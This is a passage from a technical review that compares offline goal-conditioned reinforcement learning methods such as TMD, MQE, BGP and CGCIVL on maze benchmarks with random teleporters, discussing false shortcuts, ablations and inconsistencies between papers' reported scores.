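| Point, stitch | 9 | 29 | 34 | 25 |
| Ant, navigate | 35 | 27 | 42 | 35 |
| Ant, stitch | 17 | 29 | 36 | 17 |
| Ant, explore | 2 | 50 | 34 | 7 |

QRL averages 13% over the five datasets, GCIQL 22%, and TMD and HIQL 33% each. A quasimetric network therefore gives no general advantage here, although TMD clearly leads on the noisy "explore" data.

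QRL's weakness in the point maze is specific to the teleporters, or at least to this layout. On navigate data, it reaches 86% in the large point maze and 68% in the giant one, ahead of HIQL in both, but only 4% in the maze with teleporters.

If only one exit leads to the goal, an agent that always jumps into the teleporter succeeds a third of the time, so a success rate near one third may reflect chance. Bae and colleagues also built versions of the ant maze with zero to four active entrances. On stitch data, HIQL failed when there were no teleporters and reached about 33% when there were some, because chance occasionally carried it to the goal. A higher score in a teleport maze can therefore come from jumping more often. QRL's 4% is far below the success rate of an agent that always jumps, so a false shortcut through the teleporter cannot be its only problem.

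### How TMD averages over outcomes

TMD learns the successor distance d, for which e^(−d) equals the discounted value of arriving at the goal. Its network embeds both states s and state-action pairs (s,a), so it can measure how far the goal is once the agent has chosen an action.

Training starts from contrastive learning, which fits the distances under the recorded behaviour. TMD adds two constraints that turn these into optimal distances. One is action invariance,

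d(s,(s,a)) = 0 for every action a,

since choosing an action takes no time. The triangle inequality then gives d(s,g) ≤ d(s,(s,a)) + d((s,a),g) = d((s,a),g). The distance from a state can therefore never exceed the distance after its best action, and TMD gets the effect of a maximum over actions without computing one.

The other constraint ties an action to its outcomes:

e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ × the average of e^(−d(s′,g)) over next states s′.

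Suppose the goal is one step beyond one exit and unreachable from the other two. The right-hand side is 0.99 × (0.99 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.327, which corresponds to a distance of 111 steps. QRL's limits would allow a distance of at most 2 steps. TMD's loss for this constraint is lowest at the average over sampled outcomes, so one lucky recorded outcome cannot determine the distance by itself.

Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the constraints and the triangle inequality leads to the optimal successor distance, even with random outcomes, if the recorded behaviour covers all states and actions. The proof starts from the true distances under that behaviour, which are never too short. This matters because no step of the idealised algorithm lengthens a distance between two states, since the triangle inequality only shortens such distances and the averaging changes only distances that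 start from a state-action pair. A false shortcut present at the start would therefore remain, as it does under the transitive update. In practice, the contrastive loss is applied throughout training and could lengthen the false distance.

Myers and colleagues tested three teleport datasets. CMD (Contrastive Metric Distillation) is the most informative comparison because it combines a quasimetric network with contrastive learning but leaves out both constraints. Its critic also has a different architecture. The last column gives results for plain imitation of the recordings.

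| Teleport maze | TMD | CMD | QRL | GCIVL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, stitch | 29.3 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 44.4 | 31.5 |
| Ant, explore | 49.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 32.0 | 2.4 |
| Ant from images, stitch | 38.5 | 36.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 31.8 |

TMD beats QRL on all three. In the point maze, however, GCIVL does much better than TMD with an ordinary network, and imitation does about as well as TMD. An ablation on the same dataset suggests that TMD's gains over other quasimetric methods come from its training losses. The network obeyed the triangle inequality in every version, but removing either constraint lowered success to roughly the level of QRL and plain contrastive learning, and removing the contrastive loss lowered it further.

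### Targets several steps ahead

Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), which Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) present in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keeps TMD's kind of network and action invariance but drops the contrastive loss. For a recorded state and action, it picks a waypoint w that the same trajectory reached k steps later. The training target is

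e^(−d((s,a),g)) ← γ^k · e^(−d(w,g)).

If the waypoint came 20 steps later and the network estimates that the goal is 80 steps beyond it, the target is 100 steps. MQE sets k, the number of steps to the waypoint, to 1 20% of the time. Otherwise it draws k at random, with an average of about 20 and never past the goal. Long jumps carry information about distant goals back to earlier states quickly, and single steps keep neighbouring estimates consistent.

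The drawback is that a recorded detour between s and w makes the target too long. The triangle inequality and action invariance can shorten it again, but the theorem for MQE is weaker than TMD's. For a table of values with full coverage, the MQE theorem guarantees a policy at least as good as the recorded behaviour, but not optimal distances.

Among quasimetric methods, MQE has the best results on long stitching tasks. The "colossal" ant maze is 50% larger than the giant one in each dimension, and crossing it can take 4,000 steps. All four datasets below consist of short trajectories.

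| Stitch data | MQE | TMD | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 59.2 | 9.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Ant, giant maze | 35.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Ant, colossal maze | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 26.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

Zheng and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single manipulation tasks and tested whether it could perform several in sequence. MQE opened a drawer and put an object inside in 5 of 15 trials, while the best of three other methods did so once.

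A quasimetric network is not sufficient for MQE's result in the giant humanoid maze, since other versions that also used one did much worse. Fixing k at 1 lowered success from 26.5% to 0%, and fixing it at 50 lowered it to 1.7%. Every alternative to the action-invariance loss scored between 7.9% and 11.3%. The quasimetric network may still be necessary, but Zheng and colleagues did not test MQE's targets on an ordinary network.

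Their plots of learned distances in a large ant maze support the same conclusion. CMD uses a quasimetric network, but its distances resembled straight-line distances, as GCIQL's did. QRL's plot had many artefacts, and MQE's followed the layout of the maze. Like the plots from Kang and colleagues, these cover only one goal in one maze.

Zheng and colleagues did not run the teleport mazes, but *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on them. On the ant's navigate data, MQE reached 49%, against 46% for HIQL, 51% for the paper's own method and 53% for Ahn and colleagues' method. The spread between training runs was 3 to 8 points, so MQE did about as well as the leading agents that use ordinary networks.

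### Path mirages and branch-aware planning

Bae and colleagues use the term "path mirage" for cases where an agent commits to a route because recorded trips along it succeeded by luck. The route exists, unlike a false shortcut through a wall, but the agent wrongly expects the same outcome again. Their proposed remedy, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), evaluates a waypoint by everything that happened after recorded agents visited it.

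BGP first trains a sequence model to predict the next five actions and states, and scores each recorded state by the uncertainty of those predictions, to find where the future is hard to predict. In most of the teleport tasks, BGP keeps the 1% of states with the highest scores, groups them into 50 or 100 clusters, and uses the recorded state nearest each cluster's centre as a landmark. It then assigns every remaining state to its nearest cluster.

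BGP then computes distances to the goal by adding up value estimates between neighbouring landmarks along the shortest path. If no path exists, it sets the distance to infinity.

The weight of an edge from landmark i to landmark j then depends on the goal. BGP collects the clusters that recorded trajectories reached after visiting j, and averages how much farther from the goal they are than i. Suppose i is 30 steps from the goal, and a teleporter at j has three exits that are 1, 40 and 60 steps from the goal. The average change is (−29 + 10 + 30)/3, or about 4 steps farther from the goal, so walking is better than using the teleporter. If one exit is a dead end, the average is infinite and the edge disappears. A planner that considered only the exit nearest the goal would estimate a route of a few steps.

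This rule is very cautious. Any dead end that occurs in the recordings removes an edge, whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in three. The rule also cannot distinguish random outcomes from the agent's choices, so if a recorded agent turned away from the goal at a junction because it was heading elsewhere, that counts against the junction too.

BGP follows the route with HIQL's two-level policy, which it trains only on goals a few clusters ahead. Its success rate was 99% and 98% on the point maze's navigate and stitch data, and 90%, 92% and 93% on the ant's three datasets. NFTR's slack weighting had reached 42% to 54% on the four navigate and stitch datasets. BGP's success rate also stayed high as Bae and colleagues raised the number of entrances from zero to four.

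The ablations average the ant's navigate and stitch data.

| Version of BGP | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 91.2 |
| Uncertainty one step ahead instead of five | 86.7 |
| Training on goals at any distance | 84.4 |
| Random landmarks | 69.4 |
| Direct value estimates as distances to the goal | 46.8 |
| Ordinary edge lengths | 44.3 |

HIQL without a planner averages 39% on these datasets, and BGP with ordinary edge lengths does little better. Breaking a trip into short hops helped a lot in mazes without randomness, but it is not enough when one of the hops has a random outcome. The version with direct value estimates keeps the branch-aware rule and still fails, probably because a value network always outputs a finite number, so an edge that can lead to a dead end is no longer ruled out. BGP's protection seems to depend on knowing which places have no recorded route to the goal, and that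 information comes from the data rather than from a constraint on the distances.

Bae and colleagues chose the number of landmarks and the uncertainty cutoff separately for each dataset, which inflates the headline figures. They measured the effect on the ant's navigate data by simulating a search over 60 configurations. Expected success after one evaluation was 65%, well above HIQL's 42%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%. After 35 evaluations, expected success was 80%.

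### Goals that no recording connects to the start

*Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the second source of false shortcuts. Ke, Lin and colleagues call a state and a goal connected if a chain of recorded steps leads from the state to the goal, even if the steps come from different trajectories. They argue that training tends to leave the value too high for unconnected pairs.

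In their example, recorded steps lead from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to the goal and from s₁ to s₃, but no recorded route leads from s₃ to the goal. Suppose the value of s₃ happens to start at 0, the correct value for the goal itself. If no recorded step leaves s₃, no update corrects this error. The next update at s₁ uses the better of its two neighbours' values, so it sets the distance to the goal to one step instead of two, and the policy heads for s₃.

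No triangle test would notice, because the update has made the estimate at s₁ agree with the error at s₃.

Ke and colleagues prove that the error at a state is at most the error of the latest update plus γ times the largest error among its possible successors. This bound allows errors to spread but does not show that they do, though their experiment on GCIVL adds some evidence. In the large point maze with navigate data, GCIVL did best when all training goals came from the same trajectory as the state, and mixing in random goals made it worse. With stitch data it failed whatever the mix, although random goals are meant to enable stitching.

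Their method, CGCIVL (Conservative Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning), adds a penalty that lowers the value of randomly chosen state-goal pairs, which increases the estimated distance from state to goal. Used alone, the penalty would also increase the distance for pairs that the agent could connect by stitching. A quasimetric network prevents this, as it does in QRL, because the distance between two connected states cannot exceed the sum of the distances over the recorded stretches that link them, and those are estimated accurately. The penalty can still increase the distance between unconnected pairs.

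Wang and colleagues attributed their failure on Fetch to imposing the inequality on values that were still changing, so CGCIVL avoids doing this. An ordinary network learns by Bellman updates. A second network, an IQE, learns to copy its values under the penalty, and training then moves the ordinary network's values towards the IQE's on random pairs. The policy has two levels, like HIQL's.

Ke and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and plotted learning curves for point mazes. Without the penalty, the agent struggled in the giant maze on both navigate and stitch data, even though it still had its quasimetric network. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance. Success fell sharply without the quasimetric copy, most of all on stitch data, so neither part can replace the other in these mazes.

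The experiments only loosely match the theory. The proof that CGCIVL separates connected from unconnected pairs takes the limit as the share of same-trajectory goals approaches 100%. For stitching, the experiments set this share to 50% in the ordinary network and typically 80% in the quasimetric one.

The benchmark results favour quasimetric networks on point mazes with stitch data. In the giant maze, CGCIVL reached 81% and QRL 50%, while HIQL, GCIVL, GCIQL and contrastive learning all scored zero. Averaged over three maze sizes, CGCIVL reached 89%, QRL 71% and HIQL, the best of the others, 29%. The rolling point is easy to steer, so success probably depends more on the learned distances than it does with other robots. With the ant, the averages were 69% for CGCIVL, 62% for HIQL and 26% for QRL.

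CGCIVL's advantage does not carry over to random outcomes. In Bae and colleagues' teleport mazes, it scored 28% and 37% with the point agent and 29%, 36% and 53% with the ant. It averaged 37% against HIQL's 33%, and its results varied widely between training runs. A lucky teleport is a recorded step, so under Ke and colleagues' definition it connects the entrance to the exit. The quasimetric network then protects this false shortcut from the penalty, as it would a real connection.

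### Differences that success rates cannot separate

A gap between TMD's and HIQL's scores could come from differences in their networks, training objectives, policies or amount of tuning. TMD has a single policy, while HIQL's has two levels. Myers and colleagues also set the weight of TMD's constraints according to how much randomness and stitching they expected in each environment. None of the teleport comparisons changes only the network, and the scores don't measure how many distances are wrong.

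The same agent's scores can also vary widely across papers. For TMD on the giant point maze with navigate data, Zheng and colleagues report 39.9% and Bae and colleagues report 1%. For HIQL on the giant ant maze with stitch data, Ke and colleagues report 25% and Bae and colleagues report 2%. Ke and colleagues trained their own agent for two million steps there, twice the usual number, and may have done the same for HIQL. On the giant humanoid maze with stitch data, Zheng and colleagues report 26.5% for MQE and 3.3% for HIQL. But on the smaller "large" maze, Zemtsov and colleagues report 18% for MQE and 32% for HIQL.

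A few entries may be mistakes. Bae and colleagues list contrastive learning at 44% on the point maze's teleport-stitch data. Myers and colleagues list it at 4.1% and GCIVL at 44.4%, so Bae and colleagues' contrastive learning column may contain GCIVL's results. On the ant's teleport-stitch data, Bae and colleagues' entries for QRL and GCIQL are identical, including the spread between runs. Correcting QRL's entry would bring its average near HIQL's only if the true figure were several times higher than the one listed.
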